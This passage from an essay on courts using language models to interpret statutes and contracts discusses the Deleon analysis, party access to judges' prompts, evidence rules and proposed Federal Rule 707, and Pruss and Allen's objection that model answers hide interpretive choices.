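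The analysis is persuasive, but only part of it came from the model. The model's output mentioned a "broader sense" of the phrase but did not identify the two uses of "restrained". Professional linguists identified them, partly by thinking about examples they had found doubtful. They believe a judge could discover the ambiguity through this kind of prompting, but they did not test the method on judges.

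The method also can't show how many people would call the cashier physically restrained. A model will produce an argument for whichever side the user requests, so the argument is no evidence that speakers agree with it. The method is a safer way to use a model because it relies on other evidence to establish what speakers understand.

### Who asks, and who can answer

If a judge questions a model while writing an opinion, the parties may learn of it only when the court publishes the decision. By then they can't suggest a different prompt or point out that the judge's prompt left out half the clause. If a party runs the query, the other side can respond in its own brief, but the party has an incentive to search for a prompt that produces a favourable answer.

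Miller would leave the query to the judge. Because the parties' suggestions are self-interested, he thinks the judge should generally refuse them, except perhaps where both sides agree on a prompt. Waldon and colleagues insist that opposing parties be able to question the same model. A court could do both by sending the parties its prompts and results before ruling and inviting each side to submit other wordings. The parties' self-interest would then help, because each side would look for weaknesses in a result that hurt it. This would also address much of Scher's concern about judges consulting outsiders without the parties' knowledge.

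An expert witness could run thousands of prompts, hand over the data and answer questions from both sides. But the expert's fee would remove the main attraction of models, which Arbel and Hoffman recommended for disputes too small to justify hiring experts. The fee could also easily exceed the cost of a simple survey.

### Evidence rules and a judge's own research

The rules of evidence probably don't limit a judge's own queries to a language model about what a statute means. They mostly govern what the parties may use to prove the facts of a case, whereas the meaning of a statute is usually a question of law for the judge, who can consult a dictionary that hasn't been admitted into evidence. Even on some factual matters, such as whether a witness is qualified to testify, the court "is not bound by evidence rules" under Rule 104(a) of the federal rules, except those on privilege. The rules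 can matter more for contracts, because the meaning of an unclear contract can become a question of fact for a jury. An expert who relied on a model's answers would then have to satisfy Rule 702, which requires reliable methods.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply similar requirements to some AI output that a party presents at trial without an expert. Under the latest draft from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the party would have to notify the other side and show that the output rests on sufficient data and a reliable method. The party would ordinarily still need an expert to explain the system. The draft would not have applied to *Snell*, *Deleon* or *Ross*, because appeals judges queried the models themselves.

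The committee's explanatory note is still useful because it covers validity better than the checklist does. Under the note, a court should consider whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. Studies showing a low error rate could make up for the lack of an explanation of how the system reaches its results. It would be hard to show that a chatbot's answer about "landscaping" meets this standard. The company behind the chatbot keeps the training data secret, and in the closest validation studies, on insurance disputes and decided cases, the best models missed the majority view about one time in five or six.

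The rule may never take effect. In May 2025 the committee voted 8 to 1 to publish an earlier version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commenters thought the problem had not yet arisen, and most found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but recommended no action on it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

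Some other courts are also at an early stage of developing safeguards. In November 2026 the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) created an 18-member standing committee to develop safeguards and ethical standards for courts' use of AI. Its announcement covers confidentiality, security, fairness and judicial independence, but not the interpretation of legal texts. Wilbur reported in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) that Ontario is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes in civil cases.

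### Pruss and Allen's objection

Even if the safeguards worked and a model could report very accurately what ordinary readers think, at least one objection would remain. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, accept that such accuracy may be possible in theory but object to using it to settle legal meaning.

The proposed safeguards rest on the premise that finding an ordinary meaning requires choices that no measurement can settle, especially about which context matters. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 law against discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch, a textualist, held that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would accept the same trait in a woman. Justice Alito, also a textualist, replied that hardly any American in 1964 would have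 read the law that way. They disagreed about whether the attitudes of 1964 belong to the context, which even a perfect poll of those attitudes couldn't settle.

Pruss and Allen add that the ordinary reader is partly a construction, since deciding what a reasonable reader would think involves judging what is reasonable. Engel and McAdams picked the prompt that best matched a survey. Pruss and Allen argue that they thereby chose the right answer first and then adjusted the model until it reproduced that answer.

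Their next premise is that a model's answers look like measurements, which hides these choices. They accept that answers might become more consistent if every judge used the same model and prompt, but the choices would remain. Engineers would make some when designing the model and selecting its training text, and the people who rate its replies would make others. A reader of the judge's opinion would see only a result that looked objective.

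The last premise concerns what makes judging legitimate. A judge has a duty to decide the case and say what the law is. Handing the decision to a poll, or to a model that imitates one, would remove the judge's personal bias, as a coin toss would, but the judge would be giving up that duty. Newsom denies that he would apply a chatbot's definition mechanically. Pruss and Allen reply that the methods he and others propose sometimes come close to doing so. In *Deleon*, for example, if "physically restrained" requires touch or an object that holds someone, and the robber used neither, the definition alone decides whether anyone was physically restrained.

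Pruss and Allen conclude that courts should treat a model's answer about what "vehicle" means as flawed evidence, no more definitive than a dictionary. They would never let a model decide whether a parent with a stroller broke a rule banning vehicles from a park.

The best reply to the objection that language models involve hidden choices is that dictionaries and intuition do too. Pruss and Allen largely concede this about dictionaries and corpora, though they think models are more opaque. Commercial chatbots are, but this is less clearly true of a saved open model with a full record of its prompts. An opponent can test such a model with reworded questions, but can't test a judge's intuition that way, and the intuition may leave no record.

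The reply shows that judges can't escape hidden choices by avoiding models. It doesn't show that models make judging objective, which is the claim Pruss and Allen mainly attack. Nor does it give a reason to believe a model's answer, since the faults of dictionaries only justify trusting dictionaries less.

Their premise about discretion also does not fully support their conclusion. A judge must choose which question to ask, but some of those questions have factual answers. A court might decide that fining the cyclist would be unfair unless most people at the gate would have understood the sign to ban bicycles. What those people would have understood is a fact, and a judge who guessed it wrong would treat the cyclist unfairly, however carefully the judge explained the guess.

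The premise about legitimacy rules out handing over the decision, but not using facts that someone else has established. A judge could write that most policyholders would read a clause in a certain way and that the insurer should be held to that reading. The judge can take responsibility for this reason, and a higher court can review it. But the judge also needs grounds for believing the claim about policyholders. With a survey, she could cite the answers people gave about that clause, whereas with a model she could cite only how well it had predicted people's answers about other clauses.
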